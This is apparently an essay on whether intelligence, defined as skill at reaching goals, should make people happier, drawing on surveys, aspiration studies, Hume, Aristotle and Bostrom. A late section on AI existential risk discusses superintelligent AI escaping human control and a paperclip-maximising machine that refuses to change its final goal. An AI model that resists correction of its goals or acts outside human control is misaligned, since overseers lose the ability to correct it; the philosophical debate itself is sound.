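In *Money matters (especially if you are good at math)*, Bjälkebring and Peters (2021) analysed surveys of 5,525 American adults who had taken an eight-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. A typical question asked how many people out of 1,000 would be expected to get a disease if the chance of catching it was 10 percent.

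People who were better with numbers had considerably higher incomes but were hardly any more satisfied with their lives. Numeracy correlated with income at 0.39 and with life satisfaction at 0.03. Each extra correct answer on the numeracy test went with about $4,062 more income a year, even among people with the same education, verbal intelligence and personality.

After adjustments, an increase of one standard deviation in log income went with an increase of 0.26 standard deviations in life satisfaction. If numeracy affected satisfaction only by raising income, we would expect its correlation with satisfaction to be roughly 0.39 × 0.26, or 0.10. This estimate is rough because only the 0.26 is adjusted, but something seems to have offset most of the expected benefit.

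Bjälkebring and Peters found that satisfaction depended more on income among numerate people than among others. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, each extra correct answer had the following effect at incomes one standard deviation below and above the average:

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with income | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.11 | +0.05 |

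Among people with the same low income, the more numerate were less satisfied than the less numerate, but among people with the same high income, they were more satisfied. Bjälkebring and Peters suggest that numerate people compare their incomes with other people's more often. Among the least numerate, extra income seemed to stop adding to satisfaction somewhere below $50,000 a year, but among the most numerate there was no clear point at which it stopped.

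The results for lower incomes fit the aspiration-gap explanation well. A numerate woman who earns little probably expected to earn more, or knows people with similar skills who earn more. The same gap could explain why, among people with similar jobs and pay, the more intelligent tend to be less satisfied with their jobs.

If numerate people simply had higher standards, they should be less satisfied than others at every income, but at high incomes they were more satisfied. They seem to give more weight to how their income compares with some standard, whether the comparison is favourable or not. Bjälkebring and Peters didn't measure what income people aspired to, so we can't tell whether that standard was their own goals or their neighbours' pay. The effect was also small. Allowing the relationship between income and satisfaction to vary with numeracy explained less than an additional 1 percent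 of the variance in satisfaction.

### Unmet plans for education

The best evidence against the explanation comes from people who got less education than they had planned. In *Is There a Downside to Shooting for the Stars?*, Reynolds and Baird (2010) looked at whether people who fell short of their plans had more symptoms of depression, using two national studies that followed young Americans into adulthood.

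Among people who had started with the same plans, those who fell short were more depressed. Falling short could have caused this, but so could having little education. To separate the two, Reynolds and Baird controlled for how much education people ended up with. Suppose two women left school at 18, and only one had expected to get a degree. If falling short causes distress, she should be more depressed. Reynolds and Baird found almost no such difference.

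They got the same result in both studies, and it didn't change when they allowed for people's earlier mental health, the size of the shortfall, how stable their plans had been and their resources for college. They concluded that having less education led to depression and that having hoped for more did almost no lasting harm.

Their explanation is that people adapt to failure, which they call "adaptive resilience". In *Educators should encourage college students to shoot for the stars* (2010), a press release from Kansas State University, Baird gives examples of how people do this, such as focusing on what they learned. She advises parents and teachers not to discourage weaker students from trying for college.

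We can see how much this matters by changing the model so that aspiration counts for less:

satisfaction = achievement − *k* × aspiration

When *k* is 1, this is the original model, and when *k* is 0, people care only about what they have achieved. If *g* is 0.5, the correlation between ability and satisfaction is 0 when *k* is 1, 0.25 when *k* is 0.5, and 0.5 when *k* is 0. So if aspirations made no difference to satisfaction, as Reynolds and Baird's result seems to imply for depression, high goals could not hide the effect of ability on satisfaction.

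One defence of the explanation is that people who plan for a degree may be more hopeful or have more supportive parents than people who don't, which could protect them from depression and cancel out the harm of falling short. Reynolds and Baird allowed for some of these advantages, but probably not all. Another defence is that someone can be disappointed with her life without being depressed.

I think the most plausible defence is that people's aspirations may have changed since they made these plans in their youth. By 30, a woman who once expected to be a lawyer may no longer want to be one, so her present aspiration gap could be zero. If adaptive resilience partly means lowering one's aspirations, it is compatible with the view that satisfaction depends on the gap.

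Other researchers have found more harm. Deborah Carr reported in 1997 that women in Wisconsin who had fallen short of their earlier career goals were more depressed in middle age, even after she allowed for their health and family circumstances. *Association Between Unmet Educational Aspirations and Depressive Symptoms in Working Young Adults* (Kim, Lee and Ju, 2026) studied 3,402 employed people in Seoul aged 19 to 36. Nearly a quarter said they had not received the education they wanted.

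Kim and colleagues divided these people by the reason they gave. Those who mentioned circumstances such as lack of money, illness or having to care for relatives scored 2.17 points higher on a 33-point scale of depressive symptoms than people who had got the education they wanted. Those who gave other reasons, such as failing an entrance exam, scored 0.77 points higher. The differences are about 0.32 and 0.11 standard deviations, after adjusting for education, income, health and many other factors.

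The smaller figure is more relevant here, because poverty and illness can make people miserable whatever they had hoped for, while failing an exam is closer to an ordinary case of aiming too high. Since the survey took place at one time, depressed people may also have been more inclined to look back and feel they had missed out.

*When Aspirations Exceed Expectations* suggests that a different gap may matter, the one between what people want and what they expect to get. Among 85 students writing a thesis, those who wanted a higher grade than they expected were more depressed at both the start and the end of the academic year. Among 2,820 people in another group, those who wanted more education than they expected to get were more depressed both at the time and five years later. This was true whether or not they got the education they wanted, so the distress can't have come only from failing.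 A clever student who aims high and expects to succeed would have no such gap.

A high goal seems to reduce people's satisfaction with a particular result quite strongly, but to have a much smaller effect on whether they are depressed years later. For satisfaction with life as a whole, *k* is probably between 0 and 1. If so, the choice of goals could hide a good part of the effect of ability. It could hide all of it only if ability raised people's aspirations by more than it raised their achievements. When *k* is 0.5, for example, *g* would have to be 1.

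### A fair test

The optimisation definition concerns how well people reach goals, so a fair test would stop them from choosing easier or harder ones. Researchers could set everyone the same goal or assign goals at random, and give everyone the same time, money and information. They would then measure achievement and satisfaction separately. To test the claim about a wide range of situations, they would need many kinds of task, including some without an agreed answer, such as settling a quarrel.

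The researchers would also have to make sure that people accepted the goals. A very able student told to aim for 60 marks may privately aim for 90, and a bored student may not aim for any mark. They could ask people before the task starts whether they accept the goal they were given. They could also let another group choose their own goals, to see whether that changed the result.

| Do abler people achieve more when goals are assigned? | Are they more satisfied when goals are assigned? | Are they more satisfied when they choose? | Likely explanation |
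|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The ability test doesn't measure the ability to reach these goals |
| Yes | No | No | Doing better at these goals doesn't make people more satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | No | The choice of goals was hiding the effect of ability |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ability helps, and the choice of goals doesn't hide it |

Researchers can't assign people a career or a marriage, so the experiments would have to use small goals, and their results might not hold for whole lives. Armies and schools come closer to testing large goals, because they set many people the same goal for months. Test scores predict who succeeds there, which is good evidence about achievement but little evidence about satisfaction. Researchers could also record what people want before they know how their lives will turn out, then compare those who wanted the same things. This would be more realistic than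 an experiment, but differences in drive could still explain the results.

A critic may still complain that this defence makes the optimisation definition untestable. If clever people are happier, the definition's supporters can say that ability helps people reach their goals, and if clever people are no happier or less happy, they can say that clever people aim higher. This is like Hanson's worry that we can explain any behaviour as the successful pursuit of some preference.

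The complaint is justified if the only evidence that clever people have high aspirations is their dissatisfaction, but not if researchers measure aspirations separately and in advance. The explanation would then fail if abler people didn't aim higher, or if they were no more satisfied than others when everyone had the same goal. In the model, giving everyone the same goal raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5, a change that an experiment with 100 people could easily detect.

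## Whether people pursue happiness, and whether ability could raise it

Rising aspirations probably hide only part of ability's effect on people's satisfaction. Someone who thinks that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that IQ tests measure it, can also doubt premise 3, that people are trying to be happy, or premise 4, that ability visibly affects how happy they become.

### Choosing the less happy option

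Nearly everyone says yes when asked whether they want to be happy, so the question is not much help. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) instead gave 2,699 people in the United States a series of imaginary choices. The participants were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one choice, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most participants said both which job they would take and which would make them happier.

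People said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time. The exceptions mostly went in the same direction. In Denver, 12 percent of people expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1 percent gave the reverse answers. If the mismatches came from carelessness, that 1 percent would probably have been higher. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people were more inclined to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier.

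The table gives results for five of the choices the Cornell students faced. It leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Students who chose the option they expected to make them less happy | What most of those students chose |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 17% | Saving the airfare |
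| More sleep or higher pay | 24% | Higher pay |
| A more sociable college or a highly selective one | 25% | The selective college |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | The practical career |

The fruit choice was a check on the method, since hardly anything except enjoyment should affect it. The researchers based the college and career questions on decisions that other students had listed as important in their own lives. Of the students who thought they would be happier following their passion, more than half would take the practical career anyway.

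The Cornell students also compared the options on 11 other features. Among options they expected to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the one that offered more sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. But expected happiness mattered far more than any of these. It explained 38 percent of the variance in their choices by itself, and adding the other 11 features raised this only to 41 percent. For the choice between a passion and a career, though, adding them raised it from 24 to 37 percent.

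Only 7 percent of the students said that any such choices they had made were mistakes. But imaginary choices have no consequences, and answering both questions may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. When different people answered each question, the average gap between choosing an option and expecting to be happier with it was about a third smaller.

The same researchers studied real choices in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join. The rankings would help decide where the students spent the next three to seven years, and the system gave them almost no reason to misreport what they wanted. A programme's prestige and its appeal to the student's partner counted for more in the rankings than in the students' predictions of how happy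 they would be, while social life counted for less.

Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016), in *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being*, concluded that close to 90 percent of people seem to try to maximise their own well-being. They asked Americans to rate their well-being, then asked whether any feasible change in their lives would raise the rating. People who also care about things besides happiness should easily find ways to be happier at the expense of those things, just as a shopper can always spend more on food by spending less on other things. About 40 percent of people could think of an easy change, but only 10 to 15 percent would refuse to make it because they had other goals, which mostly concerned their relatives or their own future.

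They accept that this is an upper limit. A man who gave up music for law twenty years ago may have no feasible way of becoming happier now, even though happiness wasn't why he chose law. They also found that people who gave up some well-being for other goals had more well-being than people who didn't, perhaps because those who are badly off can't spare any.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, asked people in Britain and the United States to weigh happiness against other things. On average, they preferred happiness to income, family, career success and education, but not to health.

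Happiness is probably most people's largest single aim, and premise 3 is roughly right. The premise seems least reliable for education and careers, where high IQ scores help, so an able woman may use her advantage to get a more prestigious job instead of a more enjoyable one.

### Forgetting about happiness

Raghunathan thinks that people want happiness but lose sight of it. The Alcalde's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Happy?* (2012) reports a talk in which he called this the "fundamental happiness paradox". His main evidence is the genie quiz. He told Zhang in *If You're Given Three Wishes, Don't Forget About Happiness* that about 6 percent of people wish for happiness, but that 18 to 30 percent do when reminded that they can.

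The increase suggests that some people do forget. But a reminder is also a hint about what the questioner wants to hear. Even with the reminder, at least 70 percent of people used all three wishes for other things.

Raghunathan also thinks that clever and successful people value happiness least. According to Fortune, high achievers were the most likely to say that happiness might make them lazy, that it doesn't last, or that it is too abstract compared with money, fame or status. If he is right, premise 3 is least true of the people whose lack of happiness needs explaining. But Benjamin and colleagues found little evidence that people with more education or income were more likely to choose options they expected to make them less happy.

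Forgetting also probably doesn't explain the medical students' choices, since they had months to decide and plenty of advice. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the simpler possibility that such choices aren't mistakes and that scientists have misunderstood what people want.

### Predicting one's own feelings

People can also pursue happiness and fail to achieve it because they misjudge what will make them happy. This can't explain why the medical students ranked prestige so highly, because the researchers compared their rankings with the students' own predictions of what would make them happy.

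The best-known mistake is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. *Time heals all wounds?* describes a study by Mellers and McGraw in which people overestimated how strongly they would feel about their grades, pregnancy test results, and whether they had lost weight on a diet.

*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main reasons why people mispredict their feelings. They focus on the event and ignore everything else that will affect their mood, so someone who imagines winning the lottery thinks about her freedom but not about taxes or relatives asking for money. They also underestimate how well they will cope with bad events. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people make bad choices for their own happiness because they overlook how much they adapt. For instance, they strongly prefer higher incomes, although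 income is more weakly related to well-being than they seem to think.

The evidence for the impact bias is less consistent than this suggests. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that people sometimes underestimate their future feelings and sometimes predict them accurately. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports that Levine and colleagues attribute much of the apparent bias to the questionnaires. For example, a researcher asks a voter how she will feel if her candidate loses, and she takes the question to mean how she will feel about the result. After the election, the researcher asks how she feels in general, when she may be thinking about something else. Her two answers can differ even if she predicted her reaction to the result perfectly. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the original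 research, reject this criticism.

Even if Levine and colleagues are right, predicting one's reaction to an event isn't enough for choosing a career. A man may know exactly how pleased he will be whenever he thinks about his promotion without knowing how rarely he will think about it.

But overestimating one's feelings doesn't always lead to a bad choice. Suppose a woman expects a promotion to add 2 points to her happiness and moving nearer her friends to add 1. If the real figures are 1 and 0.5, she has exaggerated both but is still right to prefer the promotion. She chooses badly only if she exaggerates the promotion much more than the move, for example if the real figures are 0.2 and 0.5. This could happen if people get used to status faster than to company.

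Such mistakes can explain why clever people aren't much happier only if clever people make them nearly as often as everyone else. That would be a problem for the view that IQ tests measure the ability to reach goals, since predicting the results of one's actions is a large part of that ability. If people mostly want things other than happiness, premise 3 is wrong. If they want happiness but clever people are no better at predicting what will bring it, premise 3 could be true, and premise 2 is doubtful instead.

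### Personality and genes

Even someone who wants to be happy and predicts well what will make them happy may not be able to become much happier. In 1998 Kristina DeNeve and Harris Cooper combined studies of 137 personality traits and found an average correlation with well-being of about 0.19. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low, was one of the more important traits.

*Swedish Well-Being* (Nilsson, Kajonius and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 15,068 people. Of 65 possible predictors of well-being, neuroticism was the strongest, followed by loneliness. Personality and relationships predicted well-being better than income, education and other demographic factors. But the measure of well-being included questions about anxiety and depression, so part of its link with neuroticism comes from overlap between the two measures. Nilsson and colleagues also cite evidence that about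 half of the link between personality and well-being comes from people's wish to make a good impression.

Heritability is the share of the variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the heritability of well-being is usually 30 to 40 percent, but it is 60 to 70 percent for the part of well-being that stays stable throughout a person's life. These figures are compatible. Suppose that half of the variance on the day of a survey is stable, that 65 percent of this half is associated with genetic differences, and that the other half comes from passing moods unrelated to genes. The heritability of the answers on that day is then 0.5 × 0.65, or about 33 percent.

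A trait can be highly heritable and still be possible to change. Short sight is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. Heritability describes why people differ under current conditions, and a new treatment or way of life may have effects that those differences don't reveal. If a drug made everybody happier by the same amount, the heritability of happiness would stay the same. Well-being can also change much faster than genes do. Nilsson and colleagues found that older Swedes have become happier than younger ones only in the last five years or so.

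Genes may also affect happiness through what people do. If sociable people are happier because they see their friends more often, someone who is not naturally sociable might also become happier by seeing friends more often.

### Getting used to things

People adapt to many changes, which limits how much they can gain by getting what they want. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people who hadn't won. They also interviewed 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents, and these people were clearly less happy than the others, even though the study is often cited as evidence that people adapt to anything.

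Later researchers used a much better method, interviewing the same people year after year. Using a large German survey of this kind, Richard Lucas and colleagues found that people became a little more satisfied around the time they married, but on average soon returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took several years to recover. People who lost their jobs didn't fully recover even after they found new ones, and people who became disabled recovered very little.

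Good fortune can have lasting effects too. In 2020 Erik Lindqvist and colleagues reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The prizes had a much smaller effect on how happy they felt.

Ability could therefore make a lasting difference to happiness by helping people avoid unemployment and poor health, even if it did little to make a comfortable life more enjoyable. This fits the finding that people with the lowest test scores are less happy than others, while higher scores seem to make little difference among everyone else.

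### How much could ability change?

Suppose that a share *c* of the variance in happiness depends on things people can influence, and that the rest has nothing to do with ability. If ability correlates at *a* with how well people manage the things they can influence, then:

correlation between ability and happiness = *a* × √*c*

The table assumes that *a* is 0.3, which is about the middle estimate for job performance.

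| Share of happiness that people can influence | Correlation between ability and happiness |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.03 |

*Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* mentions a well-known estimate that 40 percent of happiness depends on deliberate action, but adds that this may be too high. It probably is, because the 40 percent is what was left after subtracting the shares for genes and circumstances from 100 percent, so it also includes luck and measurement error. If the estimate were right and *a* were 0.3, researchers would have found a much stronger link between IQ and happiness than they have.

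Limited control can explain the weak link on its own only if people can influence very little of their happiness or ability doesn't help much with the part they can influence. The second is quite plausible. Nilsson and colleagues report that being more sociable is one of the few popular methods that seem to make people feel better in preregistered studies, and a high IQ doesn't obviously make it easier to be sociable. With *a* at 0.1 and *c* at 10 percent, the correlation would be only 0.03.

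How much people have of something is a poor test of their ability to reach goals when they know few ways to get more of it. Every farmer in a valley may want rain, but the best farmer gets no more of it than her neighbours, so her harvest is a better measure of her skill. Even if a far more intelligent farmer would invent irrigation, and a far more intelligent person would discover how to be happy, that doesn't give us a reason to expect large differences in happiness between people with IQs of 100 and 120 who know the same few methods.

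### Pleasure and getting what one wants

If an able person is no happier than others, whether she has done well for herself depends on what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.

A student might choose a practical career over her passion, expecting to enjoy it less. Suppose she gets it, does enjoy it less, and never wishes she had chosen differently. A hedonist would say her life has gone worse for her than it could have, unless her success brought her enough pleasure to make up the difference. But he could still call her very good at reaching her goals, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for people, not about what they try to get. For him, the ability to reach goals benefits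 people only if their goals bring them pleasure.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, the student has done well by her own standards without feeling happier. Benjamin and colleagues included an even clearer case, a choice between an easier life and a career that brings fame after death. Someone who wants that fame and gets it will never enjoy having it, and no survey could ask her about it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were. A hedonist can accept this and reply that people sometimes want what is worse for them.

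Desire-satisfaction theories have trouble with desires that rest on mistakes. If a medical student wants a prestigious post only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy, getting it hardly seems a success. Many supporters of these theories therefore count only the desires she would have if well informed, or only what she wants for its own sake. On either version, mispredicting happiness matters again, because an able person may be very good at getting things that don't make her better off.

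If desire-satisfaction theories are right, life satisfaction should be better evidence of how well people are doing than their day-to-day feelings. In Denver, people's choices matched their predictions of life satisfaction 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for each of two questions about happiness. But Adler and colleagues found that people preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives, and life satisfaction also depends on how ambitious people's goals are.

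## Whether choosing goals well is part of intelligence

When an able person works hard for things that do her no good, we could say that she is intelligent but has poor goals, or that choosing such goals shows a lack of intelligence. The optimisation definition favours the first description. Legg and Hutter supply an agent's goals from outside, and Yudkowsky accepts whatever ranking the agent has, so neither rates an agent as more or less intelligent because of its goals. Stanovich does ask whether a person's goals are fitting, but he treats this as a question of rationality rather than intelligence.

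### Hume on reason and desire

The classic defence of leaving the choice of goals out of intelligence comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Some reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the rest concerns causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account only because he wants to pay what he owes. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us to act unless we care about one of them.

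Hume therefore thought that reason can't oppose a desire, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason doesn't produce impulses. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and emotions.

Hume also argued that desires can't be true or false. A belief represents the world and may misrepresent it, but anger, like thirst, doesn't represent anything. So a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. For example, a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Hume thought that if no such mistake is involved, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or a lesser good to a greater one.

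This still leaves room to criticise people's goals. A medical student who wants a prestigious post only because she wrongly expects it to make her happy has made a mistake that Hume would recognise. But a student who expects a practical career to make her less happy, and wants it anyway, has made no mistake.

One might object that people often reason their way out of a desire, as when a man longs for a drink but thinks of his children and stays at home. Hume would reply that one desire has outweighed another. Kindness to children is a calm desire, and people mistake calm desires for reason because they involve little feeling.

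### Bostrom's thesis and the definition behind it

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph. A brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

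He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis is very plausible on this definition, because searching for the best plan is much the same activity whatever the plan is for.

Bostrom considers a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, though he will mind the pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man needn't be unintelligent, because he may plan impeccably.

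Bostrom treats morality the same way. Suppose there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could still be a superb planner but lack a faculty needed to understand them fully. Bostrom can say this because he doesn't count that faculty as part of intelligence. If we did, an agent without it would be less intelligent, and the highest levels of intelligence could not be combined with every goal.

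We therefore can't use the orthogonality thesis to decide whether to define intelligence so narrowly. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that intelligence accepts goals while wisdom questions them, partly because the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This is circular, because the thesis owes its plausibility to a definition of intelligence that already excludes questioning goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) more carefully makes the thesis conditional on understanding intelligence as means-end reasoning.

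Bostrom's thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values evolved together, since what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason not to expect clever people to devote their lives to counting sand. But Bostrom also expects evolved creatures, even aliens, to care about things like food, injury and offspring, and he claims that a mind with a different origin might not.

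### Aristotle on cleverness

Aristotle distinguished cleverness, which is roughly what Bostrom calls intelligence, from practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He thought it was admirable if the goal was noble and "mere smartness" if the goal was bad. He held that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and being a good person.

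He approaches the distinction by asking what it is to deliberate well. A clever bad man may calculate correctly and get exactly what he was after, but "he will have got for himself a great evil". People think of deliberating well as a good thing, so someone who deliberates well must reach a good goal, and must do so by sound reasoning and without taking too long. Aristotle accepts that someone can deliberate well about a particular end, such as winning a lawsuit, but he distinguishes this from deliberating well without qualification.

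Aristotle thought that a practically wise person must be good, because reasoning about what to do starts from some idea of what is best, and wickedness deceives people about this. On his view, a clever, greedy man is wrong about what is worth having, and good planning can't correct that mistake.

It is less clear that Aristotle thought the intellect chooses our ends. He also writes that virtue gives us the right target and practical wisdom the right way to reach it, which sounds closer to Hume. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the passages. If our ends come from virtue, which he thought people acquire largely through habit and upbringing, then choosing goals well depends mostly on character. Someone who, like Cyril Burt, excludes moral qualities from intelligence could accept this.

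### Whether ends answer to reasons

Many later philosophers have held that we can have reasons for or against an end itself. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, points out that you shouldn't do what one of your ends requires if doing it would be wicked or crazy. A purely instrumental standard covers only whether the means would work. Way adds that if this standard were the whole of practical rationality, being moral would not always be rational.

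Parfit's man supports a more precise argument:

1. He has no false beliefs and chooses effective means, so he makes neither of the mistakes that Hume allowed.
2. He knows that pain hurts as much on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday.
3. He can't name anything about Tuesdays that makes pain matter less.
4. So he treats two pains very differently for no reason, which is an error.
5. Noticing this error takes thought, so the ability to notice it is part of intelligence.

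A follower of Hume would deny step 4, arguing that we can't give a further reason for minding pain on a Wednesday either. We just do mind it, and the man has an odder set of desires. That reply is consistent, but the man still seems to overlook something when he books his operation.

Step 5 is the weaker one. Most people would probably call him clever but mad. In milder cases we do call a goal stupid, such as when a man ruins a friendship to win an argument. But he has usually forgotten something else he wants, and Hume could also call that a mistake.

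### Two notions of intelligence in the argument about AI

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a well-known argument about AI relies on two notions of intelligence. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, including the risk of human extinction.

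They say the first premise is about general intelligence, because a superintelligent system in that premise is one that far exceeds people in nearly every mental activity. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. They accept both premises in these senses, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

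The second premise is doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, so a mind much better than ours at everything should also be able to reconsider its goals.

Using "instrumental intelligence" throughout the argument raises a problem for the first premise. Programs already play Go far better than people, and they are harmless because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to step outside the game and think, for example, of bribing its opponent. People step outside games easily. An adult may let a child win at chess because she cares more about a pleasant afternoon than about winning. But if a program could realise that it can't win at Go once it is turned off, Müller and Cannon see no reason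 why it couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that it could consider this thought but would reject it (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021). He argues that an agent needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and that this standard is its current goal until it changes that goal. A machine built to maximise paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips. Usually it wouldn't. It might if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did.

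This answers the complaint that the line between the thoughts is arbitrary. Being turned off would affect how many games the program wins, but the claim that something matters more than winning is false by the program's own standard. Häggström points out that intelligence should make false conclusions harder to reach.

He admits that his argument could fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

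Häggström's argument is strong for a machine with a single, definite final goal, but people rarely have one. He suggests that they may have no final goals at all, and that they may be willing to try out different aims because they are confused rather than because they are more intelligent. One of his closest human equivalents to the machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for heroin. This example is awkward for his argument, because many people would think the addict more intelligent if he could ask whether heroin was worth it.

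People who change their goals may be changing their minds about means, or finding out what they wanted all along, so the change doesn't show that they have reasoned about final ends.

### Subgoals and stopping points

People often say "choosing a goal" when they mean choosing a subgoal, which is a goal someone pursues because it leads to another. The woman who wants to live near her sister may decide to save for a house, then realise that renting would get her there sooner. The optimisation definition already covers choosing subgoals well, because an agent that picks poor ones will achieve less.

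People also have to decide how much to aim for. In the 1950s the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it, rather than look for the best one, because they can't examine every option. He called this satisficing.

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. She would rate the flats on the market from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and each viewing costs her 2 points in time and trouble. She takes the first flat that reaches her threshold, *t*. A share (100 − *t*) ÷ 100 of flats are good enough, so on average she views 100 ÷ (100 − *t*) of them, and the one she takes is on average halfway between *t* and 100. Her average result is therefore:

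(100 + *t*) ÷ 2 − 2 × 100 ÷ (100 − *t*)

| Threshold | Average number of viewings | Average rating of the flat she takes | Rating minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best threshold is 80. If she has already found a flat rated 80, another viewing gives her a 20 percent chance of finding a better one, which would be better by 10 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, the same as she loses by making the viewing. A more efficient searcher, who loses only 0.5 points per viewing, should hold out for 90. So abler people can have good reason to aim higher.

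In real life she wouldn't know how good the flats on the market were. Simon suggested that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't. Someone who does this well will usually end up with a better flat for less trouble. The optimisation definition therefore covers this skill too, as long as she already knows how much she values a better flat compared with her time.

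That proviso can be hard to meet. In 2006 Sheena Iyengar and colleagues reported that students who tried hardest to find the best possible job got starting salaries about 20 percent higher than other students did, but were less satisfied with their jobs. Whether they aimed too high depends on how much salary matters compared with satisfaction, which no stopping rule can determine.

Some work also has no natural stopping point. Graham (2007), in *Is It Worth Being Wise?*, argues that someone choosing among given options can do no better than pick the best one every time, but there is no limit to how well a novelist or mathematician could do. He writes that he goes to bed discontented four nights out of five when working on an essay. To decide when a book is good enough, a novelist needs some idea of what she wants from it, and she may have to work that out as she writes.

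### Coming to want something new

People sometimes acquire new ends. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. Callard calls learning to value something "aspiration", which is different from having a level of achievement in mind.

The student can't be acting on a love of the music, because she doesn't love it yet. If she were taking the class only to get an easy grade or impress her friends, she would have no reason to keep listening once she had done so. Callard thinks people in this position act on what she calls proleptic reasons. The student believes that the music is worth loving, knows that she doesn't yet understand why, and uses other motives to keep herself going, such as a treat she promises herself if she stays awake until the end of a symphony.

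Callard regards forming new ends as a kind of learning, which people can do well or badly. A good learner notices that she is bored because her attention has wandered, or finds a better teacher. If that is right, it involves something very like intelligence, even though the student doesn't start with a clear goal and look for the best way to reach it.

Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which a man who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that the man may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a father. Either desire would make having the child a means to an end he already has. Callard could reply that he has only a vague idea of what this caring is like, and that understanding it better is part of what he hopes for.

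Weinbaum and Veitas raise a related objection to Legg and Hutter's definition. They argue that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem, but general intelligence begins earlier, with forming the problems to solve. We can't avoid this objection by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others, because whatever it did to achieve some of them would work against the rest. For instance, moving to the city for a career gets in the way of running a farm.

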